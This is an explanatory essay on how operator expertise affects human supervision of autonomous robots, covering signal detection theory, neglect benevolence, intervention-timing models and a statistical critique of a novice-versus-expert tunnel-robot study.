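# How Operator Expertise Shapes Human Oversight of Autonomous Systems

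## What does an operator do, and what counts as expertise?

In supervisory control, a machine carries out a task by itself while a person, the operator, oversees it. The operator sets the goal, watches the progress, and can stop the machine, redirect it or take over. Pilots do this with autopilots, control-room staff with power stations, and programmers with AI agents (programs that pursue a goal over many steps without waiting for instructions at each one). Most of the time the operator doesn't need to intervene, and the hard part of the job is noticing when they do.

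Experienced people may be better at overseeing autonomous systems than beginners, but researchers have tested this directly only a few times, and the word "experienced" covers several different things. The question matters beyond robotics because people in many fields now regard human oversight as a critical, perhaps final, safeguard against the risks of AI systems, as Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) observe in *Keeping an Eye on AI*.

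### The operator's job

The idea of supervisory control is decades older than AI agents. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, discussed it for remotely controlled underwater vehicles that search for and recover objects. A few years later, a US National Research Council workshop tried to define the term. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) gives a strict sense in which the operator sets the starting conditions for a computer, adjusts it from time to time and receives information from it. The computer "closes the control loop", meaning that it senses what is happening, acts, and corrects its own action. In their simplest example, a lift's doors close automatically, and an attendant who sees a passenger coming presses a button to reopen them.

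Sheridan and Hennessy describe the work as a cycle in which the operator plans, instructs the computer, monitors what it does, intervenes when necessary, and learns from the result to plan better. Sheridan's *Automation* also lists diagnosing problems as a separate step between monitoring and intervening. Monitoring and small adjustments follow each other closely, but what the operator learns feeds back into planning only at long intervals. Operators gain experience through that slow feedback, so a single afternoon in a laboratory will show little of that learning.

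One example is operating a tracked robot that explores an unknown tunnel and maps it along the way. The operator sits somewhere else, watches the map grow on a screen next to the camera pictures, and can click on a point for the robot to drive to. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) used a simulator of this kind to compare novices with more experienced operators. If the robot stops in front of some rubble, it may be working out a new route and will back up and drive on within half a minute, or it may have wedged a track and will stay there until somebody helps. These two stalls can look much the same on the screen.

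The operator can therefore make two kinds of error. A needless intervention is one where the robot would have done as well or better alone. For example, the operator clicks on a new destination when the robot has almost finished computing a route. The robot drops that route, and the mission loses time or the robot ends up in a worse tunnel. A missed intervention is one where the robot needed help and the operator gave none, or gave it too late. No habit prevents both errors. An operator who intervenes at every pause will never leave a stuck robot waiting, but will interrupt many robots that don't need help.

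After spotting a problem, an operator must also decide whether intervening would help. *The psychodynamics of human-machine interaction*, a handbook chapter, compares the automatic system to a talented assistant. The operator first estimates the system's state, then decides whether it needs additional human skill. An operator can be right that the robot has a problem and still intervene needlessly, because the help makes nothing better. Operators can also fail to intervene when they should. Gaube and colleagues point out that an overseer needs both the understanding to recognise that action is due and enough control to carry it out, so a person who has the understanding but not the control will miss interventions even though their judgement is sound.

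*Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (2023) documents a 60-minute run in which one supervisor oversaw a fleet of underground robots. The supervisor took over five times, for 217 seconds on average, or about eighteen minutes of hands-on control in total. More than half of that time went into a single ten-minute effort to get one robot through fog, which earned the team extra points. Another attempt failed because the connection to the robot kept dropping out.

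Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022) studied 16 search and rescue missions in *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*. Operators often described their involvement as minimal and said they were comfortable leaving the robots alone when the team was doing well, but they differed in how much control they liked to keep. According to Jiang and colleagues, all of these operators were experts. Their differences in style are a first reason not to judge skill by the number of interventions alone.

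### Three kinds of experience

A mine rescuer with twenty years underground would probably be good at judging the stalled robot. She knows which slopes a tracked vehicle can climb and how loose rock behaves under weight. This is domain expertise, or skill in the task itself, and she would have it even if robots did not exist.

An engineer who has never been in a mine but has watched this particular robot for hundreds of hours has a different kind of knowledge, system experience. He has seen that the robot usually reverses and tries again before it stops, and that it rarely frees itself once one track is off the ground. *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* (Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar distinction between a person's general attitude toward machines and "learned trust", which develops as an operator works with one specific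 system, finds out what it can do and comes to expect a certain reliability from it.

Practice at supervising is a different kind of expertise from knowing the rubble or the robot. A shift operator from a chemical plant may know nothing about tunnels or robots, but she has spent years dividing her attention between processes that mostly run themselves and deciding which of two alarms can wait. How much of that skill carries over to another machine is an open question.

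When the robot stalls, domain expertise helps an operator judge whether a vehicle can get past the obstacle at all, while system experience helps her judge whether this robot will find the way without help. A person may be excellent at one and hopeless at the other, and the mine rescuer could easily do worse than a beginner if she assumes that the robot understands the tunnel as she does. Sheridan and Hennessy similarly warn that old skills can get in the way where a new control task differs from a familiar one. Skill carries over to the extent that the two tasks are alike, including in their dynamics, their rewards and even the look of the control room.

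Inexperience can also make people either less or more willing to rely on a system. Sheridan and Hennessy expected novices to distrust a new system, and thought this was usually appropriate. But they also cite a 1982 finding by Wood that relative novices may hand a task to a computer algorithm even when they have ready evidence that they could do it better and faster themselves.

Studies often merge these kinds of experience, mostly because suitable people are scarce. Jiang and colleagues sorted their participants afterwards, using a questionnaire about their background. The "experienced" group had substantial experience with the simulator or in AI and robotics, and its members had used the simulator for between one and five years. The "intermediate" group knew something of AI and robotics but was new to the simulator and the mission. Comparing these groups comes fairly close to isolating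 system experience, but the experienced group may also have known more about robotics. The study had no group that knew the simulator well but knew little about robotics, and no participants whose expertise came from a career in tunnels.

In medicine, an expert is typically someone with a professional certificate, which is evidence of domain expertise but not of skill with the ward's software. A company that logs its users' activity can count sessions, which measures exposure to one product but not skill at the underlying work. Hours of practice are also hard to compare, because the time needed to become skilled depends on the system. According to the workshop's report, 10 to 20 hours is enough to come near full skill at monitoring a very simple system. The report cites an estimate of at least 100 to 400 hours for more typical cases, and says that manual skill at a complex industrial plant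 is still improving after hundreds or thousands of hours.

### Telling skill from caution

Suppose one operator steps in quickly when a robot stalls and another waits longer. The one who waits may be better at telling which stalls are serious, or she may be no better at it and simply want stronger evidence before she acts. Psychologists' standard method for separating these possibilities is signal detection theory.

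The theory treats each stall as giving the operator an impression of how bad things are. Stalls that need help look worse on average than stalls that clear by themselves, but the two sets of impressions overlap, so no operator can sort them perfectly. Sensitivity is the distance between the two sets for a given operator, in other words how well that person tells them apart. The criterion is how bad a stall has to look before the person acts. To estimate both, a researcher needs just two proportions: the hit rate H, the share of stalls needing help in which the operator stepped in, and the false-alarm rate FA, the share of self-clearing stalls in which the operator stepped in anyway. Then

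d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

where d′ (read "d-prime") is sensitivity and c is the criterion. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0, proportions above one half give positive values and proportions below it negative ones. A higher d′ means better discrimination. A positive c means that the person leans towards leaving the robot alone, and a negative c that the person leans towards stepping in. *Mistaking imagination for reality*, a study of visual perception, uses both formulas in this form, and also deals with a practical snag: a hit rate of exactly 1 or a false-alarm rate of exactly 0 distorts the estimates, so its analysis adds half a count to the cell in question. This will matter for any study in which each expert supervises only a handful of runs, where a perfect score is easy to get by luck.

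Of 200 hypothetical stalls, 100 need help and 100 would clear alone. Ines, who is quick to act, steps in during 90 of the stalls that need help and 40 of those that do not. Tom, who is more patient, steps in during 60 and 10. For Ines, z(0.90) is 1.28 and z(0.40) is −0.25, which gives a d′ of 1.53 and a c of −0.51. For Tom, z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.10) is −1.28, so his d′ is also 1.53, but his c is +0.51. Their equal d′ means they are equally good at telling which stalls need help, while Ruth, in the last row, is better at it than either of them.

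| Operator | H | FA | d′ | c | Interventions | Missed | Needless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 0.90 | 0.40 | 1.53 | −0.51 | 130 | 10 | 40 |
| Tom | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1.53 | +0.51 | 70 | 40 | 10 |
| Ruth | 0.90 | 0.10 | 2.56 | 0 | 100 | 10 | 10 |

Tom intervenes about half as often as Ines but knows no more than she does about which stalls are serious, so he makes fewer needless interventions and misses more necessary ones. Ruth knows more than either of them, and she intervenes more often than Tom. Ranking the three by how rarely they intervene would put Tom first, even though Ruth has the most expertise.

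The mix of cases can hide this. If the robot improves so that only 20 of the 200 stalls need help, and the operators keep their habits, Ines makes 74 errors (2 missed interventions and 72 needless ones) and Tom makes 26 (8 missed and 18 needless). Tom looks far more competent, but he is no better than before at telling which stalls need help. He makes fewer errors because his patience suits a reliable robot. Whether it also suits the mission depends on the consequences of each kind of error. If a missed intervention wastes ten minutes and a needless one wastes one minute, Tom's 26 errors waste 98 minutes and Ines's 74 waste 92.

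An operator's criterion can therefore move without the operator learning anything about the robot. Sheridan and Hennessy note that whether operators favour speed or accuracy depends on how likely they think events are and what they expect to gain or lose, and that peer pressure, training and management policy can all affect those perceptions. If a memo threatened to dock pay for lost robots, Tom's criterion would probably be close to Ines's by the next morning. The same reasoning applies to AI systems that produce documents or decisions. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection theory to people who check AI outputs for inaccurate or unfair results.

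The theory in this form deals with yes-or-no decisions, but an operator also chooses when to act. Waiting gives any operator, novice or expert, more evidence, since a robot that has not moved for a minute is more likely to be wedged than one that stopped two seconds ago. Operators who intervene later can therefore make fewer needless interventions without any special insight, though a wedged robot stays stuck while they wait. Acting later does not by itself show better judgement, so a study would have to find that experienced operators make fewer errors of one kind without making more of the other, or that they can tell more accurately from the same few seconds of stall whether a robot is wedged.

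A late response can also have less flattering causes. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) reviews the behaviours that researchers use as signs of trust. An operator who leaves the system alone may trust it for good reason, may have slipped into automation complacency (checking less because the system has usually been right), or may just be busy with something else. Slow reactions are also ambiguous. They can come from over-reliance that leaves a person unprepared to respond, but Kohn and colleagues call the evidence on response times mixed. They recommend pairing behavioural measures with direct questions to the operator. For judging interventions, it would help even more to know what the robot would have done if nobody had touched it. A simulator can show this by running the same stall again without the operator. In a real tunnel, an operator who steps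 in too soon may never find out that the robot was about to move.

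## When is it better to wait, and when do people actually step in?

Whether an operator should wait depends on what the system will do if she leaves it alone. Some systems get steadily worse without attention, while others are correcting themselves and a new command would set them back. Robotics researchers use the term neglect tolerance for the first situation and neglect benevolence for the second, and an ideal operator would know which one she is facing.

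### Neglect tolerance and neglect benevolence

Neglect tolerance is how long a system can run unattended. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) builds it from two quantities. Neglect time is how long an operator can expect to ignore a robot before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long she must then work with the robot to restore its best performance. If a robot can run alone for 60 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of attention, the operator can attend to three others in between, so she can manage at most four. Crandall and colleagues use this arithmetic to work out how many robots one person can supervise.

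The arithmetic is based on the assumption that a robot does worse the longer nobody attends to it, which is often true. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (2011) describes an experiment in which Goodrich and colleagues ran a robot under four control systems while the user increasingly neglected it. The more the robot could decide for itself, the less its performance dropped. The assumption also implies that attention always helps, so the operator's only problem is having too little of it. But Crandall and colleagues concede in a footnote that human interaction may sometimes lower a robot's performance.

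A designer also can't tell from a robot's neglect time when operators will step in. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich suggest measuring neglect time by placing a robot at random in a test world and timing how long it makes acceptable progress on its own. In their experiments, users frequently stepped in sooner, redirecting the robot when they saw it wandering into a dead end, before it had detected a problem. Olsen and Goodrich add that users who don't trust a robot intervene much sooner.

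A system shows neglect benevolence if it performs better when the operator delays the next command. The idea comes from work on robot swarms, large groups of simple robots that each react to their neighbours. Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012), in *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*, had 21 people guide a simulated swarm of 40 robots around a field in search of targets. When the operator sent a new heading, each robot received it with a random error, and the robots then removed the differences by repeatedly averaging their headings with their neighbours'. Every new heading brought the errors back, so an operator who kept adjusting the swarm never gave it time to settle on one direction. Constant adjustment also risked breaking the swarm into fragments too small to register a target, which took six robots at once.

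In one condition, messages took ten seconds each way, so operators waited 20 seconds to see a command's effect. They sent about 18 commands per mission, compared with 28 without the delay, and the swarm held together better. But they found fewer targets, 16.7 on average compared with 19.9. Walker and colleagues take the better cohesion as a sign of neglect benevolence. That seems fair, but the result doesn't show that waiting helped the mission. The delay also meant that operators saw an out-of-date map. When a display predicted where the robots would be, operators found 18.9 targets, not significantly different from the condition without delay, while still sending only about 19 commands, a third fewer.

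Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues (2014) formally defined the idea in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*, and Sycara, a co-author, later presented the definition in a lecture, *Robust Human Interaction with Robotic Swarms* (2016). The definition uses the rules by which a system changes over time, a measure of performance such as the time to reach a goal, a single command the operator can give, and the states she wants the system to reach. In some states, giving the command right away may lead to worse performance than giving it later. Each such state is neglect benevolent, and a system with at least one of them exhibits neglect benevolence. If T(τ) is the total time to reach the goal when the command comes after a delay of τ, the present state is neglect benevolent when T(τ) < T(0) for some τ > 0.

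Their main result is a proof that all stable linear time-invariant systems exhibit neglect benevolence. In such a system, the rate of change is a weighted sum of the current state and the input, with constant weights, and the system settles down if nobody disturbs it.

A made-up example shows how waiting can help. Some robots are 10 metres from a meeting point and approach it at a speed of one tenth of the remaining distance per second. The operator now wants them to stop 2 metres short. If she sends the new target at once, the robots slow down as they near it and take about 44 seconds to come within 10 centimetres. If she lets them carry on towards the old meeting point, they reach the 2-metre mark after about 16 seconds, and she can send the new target then to stop them there. Had the robots started 1 metre from the meeting point, waiting would only have taken them further from where she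 wanted them. The proof guarantees that waiting is better in some states, but not that it is usually better.

The effect of waiting can be large. In Sycara's demonstration of robots changing formation, the best moment for the command was 20.6 seconds, and 10.0 seconds was too early. In another of her examples, a swarm split up when it received its new goal immediately, and only four robots arrived, whereas all of them arrived when the command came later. Nagavalli and colleagues supply an algorithm for finding the best moment, because people have limited ability to estimate it. *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction* (Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues, 2015) found that people can learn to come close.

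### How long to wait for a stalled robot

The algorithm requires a model of how the system will move, and nobody has equations that predict when a stopped robot in a collapsed tunnel will start driving again. The robot may be about to recover without human help (a self-correction), or it may be stuck for good. The rule below uses invented numbers and is not a finding from any study, but it shows what a sensible operator has to weigh.

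Suppose a share p of stalls would clear without help and the rest never would. A stall of the first kind has the same chance, λ, of clearing in each second, so it takes 1/λ seconds on average to clear if left alone. Each second of delay adds a loss of c. An intervention adds a loss of K, which covers the operator's time and any setback to the robot from being interrupted. Assume for now that interventions always work.

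When the robot stops, the chance that it will recover is p. The longer it stands there, the more pessimistic the operator should become, because most robots that were going to recover would have done so by now. After t seconds the chance that this is the recovering kind is

q(t) = p·e^(−λt) / (p·e^(−λt) + 1 − p)

The numerator is the share of all stalls that will clear but haven't yet, and the denominator adds the hopeless ones. Now she considers waiting one more second. That costs her c, and with a probability of roughly λq(t) the robot moves off during that second and saves her K. Waiting is therefore worthwhile as long as

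Kλq(t) > c

Since q(t) only ever falls, waiting never becomes worthwhile again once it has stopped being so, and she should act at that moment. If waiting is worthwhile at the start, solving for the moment gives

t* = (1/λ) · ln[ p(Kλ − c) / ((1 − p)c) ]

Say that 80% of stalls clear alone, after ten seconds on average, and that an intervention costs as much as 30 seconds of delay. Then p = 0.8, λ = 0.1, K = 30 and c = 1, and the operator should wait about 21 seconds. By that time seven out of eight recovering robots have moved, and a robot that hasn't has only a one in three chance of being the recovering kind. To find the average cost of a policy of waiting T seconds, add the expected delay to the expected cost of intervening:

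C(T) = c·[ p(1 − e^(−λT))/λ + (1 − p)T ] + K·[ p·e^(−λT) + 1 − p ]

For a wait of 21 seconds this comes to about 20 per stall, compared with 30 for acting at once.

A second operator believes that only 40% of stalls clear alone, so by the same rule she should act after about 3 seconds. She has the same goals as her patient colleague and reasons just as well, but she has a different belief about the robot. The table gives each operator's average cost per stall, depending on whose belief is right.

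| Policy | Cost if p is really 0.8 | Cost if p is really 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 30 | 30 |
| Wait 2.9 seconds (best if p = 0.4) | 26.6 | 29.7 |
| Wait 20.8 seconds (best if p = 0.8) | 20.2 | 35.5 |

Patience is how long an operator lets the system continue, or how much trouble she tolerates, before intervening. In this model it follows from her belief about the system, which can be wrong. If only 40% of stalls actually clear on their own, the operator who waits 21 seconds does worse than one who never waits.

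The two mistakes are about equally harmful here, but impatience is harder to notice. An operator who is too patient expects 70 of 100 stalls to clear while she watches, and only 35 do, so she will soon suspect that something is wrong. An operator who is too impatient expects 10 of 100 stalls to clear before she steps in, and 20 do, which is a much smaller discrepancy. She ends the other 80 stalls herself, so she never sees that 60 of them would have cleared without her. She could supervise this robot for a long time without learning that it needs her help less often than she thinks.

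How long the operator should wait depends on the penalties for delay and intervention as well as on her belief about the robot. If the delay penalty is 4 per second instead of 1, perhaps because a casualty is waiting, she should intervene immediately whatever she thinks of the robot. Even a stall that is certain to clear lasts ten seconds on average, so waiting it out would incur an average penalty of 40, compared with 30 for intervening. If the delay penalty stays at 1 per second but the intervention penalty rises to, say, K = 60 because intervening takes her away from other robots, the best wait grows from 21 to 30 seconds.

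Interventions can also do more harm than the operator realises. In *Moderating Operator Influence in Human-Swarm Systems*, Ashcraft, Goodrich and Crandall simulated an operator who directed a swarm towards the best site on a map without knowing that traps surrounded it. The traps destroyed at most 21% of the swarm when her commands could only attract robots already exploring nearby, but at least 80% when her commands could also send robots out from their base.

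Under the rule, knowing a robot well does not always justify a longer wait. Suppose an engineer has learned that this model, when it recovers, takes two seconds on average. With the other numbers unchanged, he should stop waiting after 8 seconds instead of 21, because a robot that hasn't moved by then almost certainly won't.

An operator who could immediately tell the two kinds of stall apart would do better still. She would help the stuck robots at once and leave the others alone for as long as they needed, at an average cost of 14 per stall. Her average waiting time would be a poor measure of her skill, since it would combine immediate interventions with waits of any length.

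### Stepping in when progress stalls

Nobody supervising a robot works through these formulas, but researchers who train robots on human corrections still need to predict when people will step in. Experiments with real supervisors are slow and expensive, and simulated supervisors are only useful if they behave like people.

*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar et al., 2026) recorded eight people as they each supervised a simulated robot arm on three tasks, for a total of 24 runs and about 200,000 steps. All eight were familiar with controlling robots remotely. They watched the arm through two camera views while it was learning and could take over at any time with a hand controller.

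Some earlier models assumed that people react to a bad action when they see one. To check this, Teegavarapu and colleagues trained a reference program for each task that estimates how promising any given situation is. They write this estimate as V*, and it rises as the robot gets closer to finishing. If people reacted to single bad actions, the robot's actions at the moments of intervention should have looked worse than its actions at other times. In fact they looked almost the same. The difference lay in the recent past, since V* had typically levelled off or fallen before people took over. In the resulting model, the operator intervenes with probability α when

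V*(s_t) − V*(s_(t−k)) < δ

and with another probability, β, when the gain is larger. Here s_t is the situation now, s_(t−k) is the situation k steps ago, and δ is the smallest gain over that period that still counts as progress.

Some of these interventions follow an outright failure, such as a dropped object. Others follow an efficiency judgement, meaning that the operator intervenes because the robot is making poor progress, even though it has not failed. Under the waiting rule, it makes sense for operators to consider the recent past, since q(t) depends on how long the robot has already been stuck.

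The model is far from a full account of what people do. On Teegavarapu and colleagues' held-out test data, it identified 61% of interventions, but only 17.5% of the moments it flagged were real interventions. A model based on single bad actions identified 45%, and 11% of its flags were correct. Random guessing at the rate people actually intervened scored about 8% on both measures. Stalled progress is the best predictor of the three, but people still leave the robot alone most of the time when it occurs.

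The progress-based model does better at ranking learning methods, which is a less demanding task. Teegavarapu and colleagues ranked six methods by how well a robot performed with each, first with four human supervisors and then with simulated ones. The model reproduced the human ranking exactly. This makes it useful for comparing learning methods, but a model could rank all six correctly and still be poor at predicting when a particular person will intervene.

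The result also may not carry over to other kinds of supervision. The study had only eight participants and took place entirely in simulation. According to the study's description, participants intervened when they judged that the robot was failing or making insufficient progress. If they were instructed to do so, the instructions may have produced part of the finding. Participants were also teaching the robot, and someone who wants to give a learner a useful example has less reason to hold back than someone who only wants the job done.

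Teegavarapu and colleagues fitted a single k and a single δ to everyone, which is the main gap for the question of expertise. In their model, a patient operator could be one who looks back over more steps or one who accepts a smaller gain, but they didn't fit the model to each operator separately. They also had no beginners to compare with.

The operator's view of progress may also differ from V*. Olsen and Goodrich describe a robot that closes in on its target quickly while driving into a dead-end tunnel that it will have to back out of. Someone watching the distance to the target would think the robot was doing well on the way in and badly on the way out, even though it needs to reverse. The operator would then be most tempted to intervene while the robot was correcting itself. Knowing the tunnel or the robot could help her avoid this, even if she is no more patient than anyone else.

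### How much the corrections help

The waiting rule relies on the assumption that an intervention always works, but people's corrections were not always improvements. Teegavarapu and colleagues compared what people did with what the robot was about to do at the same moment. The human action was better in 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, depending on the participant.

Whole takeovers, from when a person took control to when they gave it back, also had mixed results. In 30.1% of them, the robot ended up further from finishing than when the person stepped in, and 83.0% made less progress than the reference program would have. People also seem to be worse at rescuing a task than at doing it from the beginning. The estimated number of steps to the goal averaged 3.16 times the minimum after a correction, compared with 1.91 times for demonstrations, in which a person does the whole task.

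These figures probably make people look somewhat worse than they were. The reference program's scores determine which action counts as better, and the program has learned its own way of doing each task. If it grasps an object from the right and the person goes for the left, the person's action may get a poor score even though it would have worked. Teegavarapu and colleagues think such differences explain why human corrections diverge from what the robot eventually learns. The controls also limited participants, who could move, open and close the gripper but not turn it. But the robot was still learning, so its actions should not have been very hard to beat.

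Unreliable corrections are a reason to wait longer. If three in ten interventions in the earlier example fail and the operator has to try again at the same cost, the average cost of getting the robot moving rises from 30 to about 43, and the best wait rises from 21 to about 26 seconds. An operator who overestimates how often her corrections work will step in too early, even if she judges the robot perfectly.

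### Stepping in when errors add up

Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, model the decision in terms of mistakes. The operator has a private sense of how bad each of the system's actions is. Call this e_i for the action at step i. She keeps a running total over a window of the last w steps and intervenes when

e_(t−w) + … + e_t > A

where A is her threshold. Small errors have to accumulate before she acts, while a single grave one can take the total past the threshold at once. Hussein, Ghignone and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming*, describe neglect tolerance in much the same terms, as the time for which an operator can ignore an agent before its error exceeds a threshold. In the model of Zhu and colleagues, the threshold is the operator's own, and it can change.

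The accumulated-error model and the progress model can make different predictions about a robot that stops to compute a route. The progress model predicts that an intervention becomes likely, because the robot is making no progress. In the accumulated-error model, the prediction depends on how the operator interprets the pause. If she takes it for a fault, the total error grows every second, but if she knows that this robot always stops to plan, the pause adds nothing and she leaves the robot alone. System experience therefore fits naturally into this model, because it affects what the operator counts as an error. But Zhu and colleagues assume the accumulated-error rule to train robots, and they don't test how well it predicts when people intervene.

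They also assume that the threshold rises over time because, as the system improves, operators trust it to recover from minor errors and become less attentive. They therefore raised the target threshold step by step while collecting data. The human experts, who supervised a simulated car in traffic, treated this target as guidance and reported their actual threshold after each intervention. The scale ran from 1, for stepping in at a minor mistake such as a slight slowdown, to 4, for stepping in when a crash had already happened or the expert could no longer prevent it.

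Experts sometimes intervened late even when nobody intended them to. On several occasions the expert didn't react in time. In other cases the expert could see the car slowly going wrong and may have waited to see whether it would recover. Sometimes the expert took over too late to prevent a crash. Zhu and colleagues mention these cases only in passing and don't report how many there were, how many experts were involved, or how often the car recovered while an expert waited. Their remarks make it plausible that experts deliberately give a system time to recover, occasionally with bad results, but don't show whether waiting was the right choice overall.

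The threshold also can't distinguish an operator who is looking at her phone from one who is watching closely and waiting to see if the car recovers, since both have a high A. That may not matter much for training a robot, but only the attentive operator can still react if the car doesn't recover.

Waiting has another disadvantage when the system learns from interventions. If an expert grabs the wheel just before the car hits a tree, the car gets an example of how to avoid a tree at the last moment but no example of how to stay on the road. Zhu and colleagues measured the effect on a simulated humanoid robot, using a program as the expert because the robot is too difficult for people to control. They trained the robot on equally large sets of early, average and late interventions. It scored 4,165 with the early ones, 3,714 with the average ones and 3,343 with the late ones, and failed more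 often the later the interventions came. This would be a further disadvantage of delay in the waiting rule, so an operator who is also teaching the robot should step in sooner than one who only wants it out of the tunnel.

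## What happened when novices and experts supervised the same robot?

Jiang and colleagues had novices and experienced operators supervise the same robot, whereas only practised people corrected Teegavarapu's robot arm and only experts supervised Zhu's simulated car. They recruited 27 staff and PhD students from their own institutions, Monash University and CSIRO, Australia's national science agency: 11 novices, 11 people with intermediate experience and 5 experienced operators. The novices stepped in earlier than the others, and their help benefited the robot less. But the study is small and some of its statistics are wrong, so judging how far to trust these results takes some recalculation.

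### Four recorded tunnels

The robot was a simulated BIA5, a tracked all-terrain vehicle, which had to explore as much of an unknown tunnel as it could within a time limit. The simulator used CSIRO's autonomy software, control screen and maps from the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency in which teams, including CSIRO's, sent robots through tunnels, caves and underground urban spaces. The screen showed the map, camera pictures, the robot's planned route and a panel of status messages.

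Each participant watched an explanatory video, practised, took two short quizzes and then supervised four runs. Jiang and colleagues had recorded the robot's behaviour in advance, so everybody saw the same thing until they intervened. Each person could intervene only once per run, by placing a waypoint (a point on the map for the robot to drive to), and this ended the run. The researchers later simulated the robot's response to that waypoint and measured how much area it explored. They number the runs 1 to 4, and the table adds descriptive names.

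| Run | Earlier difficulties | Final failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1, narrow tunnel | Crosses an intersection, meets obstacles | Gets stuck in a narrow tunnel |
| 2, dead end | Hesitates at an intersection, explores a U-turn | Gets stuck at a dead end |
| 3, overlooked tunnel | Makes a U-turn, reaches an intersection | Fails to enter an unexplored tunnel |
| 4, slope | Struggles with a slope, tries again | Gets stuck near an obstacle |

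Participants saw the same recordings, so differences in timing can't come from one person having had an easier run than another. But they never saw whether their help worked, so they couldn't learn from the results. Every run also contained a failure, so the study leaves out the ordinary case of a robot that needs no help. The failures do suit the wider project's plan, described on CSIRO's web page *Learning from Human-Collaborator Actions*, to collect scenarios that trigger interventions and train a model to tell good interventions from bad ones.

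The size of the dataset implies that all 27 people intervened in all four runs. The study can therefore show when people step in, but not how often they would have left the robot alone. It also can't separate sensitivity from criterion, because that requires both cases that need help and cases that don't.

### Novices stepped in earlier

Jiang and colleagues timed each intervention against a baseline, the moment when the robot had been stuck at its final failure point for ten seconds. Novices intervened significantly earlier than the other two groups, who acted closer to the baseline. The pattern did not differ significantly from run to run.

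The timings appear in a plot, but the sums of squares in the accompanying table allow a rough estimate of the gap between the groups. If the timings are in seconds, and the intermediate and experienced groups acted at about the same time, novices acted about 70 seconds earlier on average. That is a long time for a stalled robot, which suggests the groups were often reacting to different events.

In every run, the robot had trouble at least once before the final failure. For example, it hesitated at an intersection and then moved on, or struggled with a slope and tried again. The recordings continue past these delays, so the robot evidently got through them without help. Many novices probably intervened during one of these delays. The more experienced participants seem to have let whole episodes of trouble pass, while the waiting rule covers only how long to watch a single stall.

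An early waypoint could still have helped by steering the robot away from the place where it later got stuck. But the novices couldn't have known it would get stuck there, and if they intervened because they thought it was already permanently stuck, they were wrong.

CSIRO built its robots to recover from such trouble. *Virtual Surfaces and Attitude Aware Planning and Behaviours for Negative Obstacle Navigation* (Hines, Stepanas and colleagues, 2020) describes the software the group used at an earlier stage of the competition. A planner searches for a route, and a behaviour called path follow drives the robot along it. If the robot tilts too far, another behaviour takes over to stop it tipping over. Sometimes the planner can't find a route, for instance because the map shows an impassable spot under the robot. A behaviour called decollide then moves the robot to a nearby position where planning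 works again. To an operator, the robot could seem to have stopped for no reason and then started shuffling about beside a wall.

The planner was also designed to assume that ground the robot couldn't see yet had the gentlest slope it could have, so that the robot would drive up to an edge and find out whether it was a ramp or a drop. In one cave test, Hines and colleagues watched it plan a route off a rock cliff. The planner treated the route as acceptable until the robot was close enough to estimate the slope better. If the simulated robot planned the same way, a novice who saw such a route on the screen could easily have mistaken normal exploration for an emergency.

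CSIRO's robots also had to manage without an operator for long periods. At one competition event, they were out of contact for up to ten minutes, according to *Heterogeneous Ground and Air Platforms, Homogeneous Sensing* (2021).

Jiang and colleagues think that intermediate and experienced participants waited because they were familiar with the robot's behaviour. This is plausible for the experienced group, most of whom had probably watched many such recoveries. But the intermediate participants also waited, and they had never used the simulator. They may have known from other robots that a machine often needs a moment to replan, or they may have been less worried when the robot stood still. The gap between novices and intermediates is therefore evidence for the value of general robotics knowledge, not of experience with this system. The experienced group did not wait significantly longer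 than the intermediates, so the timings are not evidence that years with this simulator added any patience.

The experiment also favoured patience because each operator could intervene only once. An operator with one chance should save it for the worst trouble, and people who knew robots may have expected worse trouble later. In a real mission, an operator who sends an unhelpful waypoint can send another a minute later. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the single intervention limited how people could express their strategies. If novices could intervene repeatedly, they might look less hasty, or they might interrupt the robot more often.

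The baseline also partly reflects the opinion of a scenario designer, who decided where each run counted as a failure and how long the robot had to be stuck. Operators who acted close to that moment were, to some extent, agreeing with the designer. The simulator is proprietary, so the people with years of practice on it probably came from the designer's organisation and may have shared its ideas about when a robot needs help. This weakens the claim that experienced operators timed their help more accurately, but it doesn't affect the finding that novices acted earlier than the others, because that comparison works with any baseline.

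### How firm is the timing result?

Jiang and colleagues compared the groups with an analysis of variance, which calculates F, the ratio of variation between groups to variation within them. They report an F of 5.35 and a p-value of 0.006 for the effect of expertise on timing. If expertise had no effect on timing, an F at least this large would occur in about six studies in a thousand.

The p-value also depends on the number of independent measurements. In this study, 27 people each supervised four runs, giving 108 timings. Jiang and colleagues used 96 degrees of freedom, which is 108 minus one for each of the 12 combinations of group and run. But this treats the four timings from one person as if they came from four different people. Someone who is impatient in one tunnel is likely to be impatient in the next, so the second timing adds less information than the first.

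*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (Makin and Orban de Xivry, 2019) explains that when researchers compare groups, the sample size should be the number of people, not the number of observations. In one example, researchers measure ten people twice and look for a correlation. The correlation should have to reach 0.63 to be significant, but if they treat the 20 measurements as independent, 0.44 is enough. This mistake is also called pseudoreplication, which *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* describes as confusing the number of data points with the number of independent samples.

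The correct number of degrees of freedom for three groups containing 27 people is 24. Jiang and colleagues call their analysis a mixed design, which would normally give that number, but theirs used 96.

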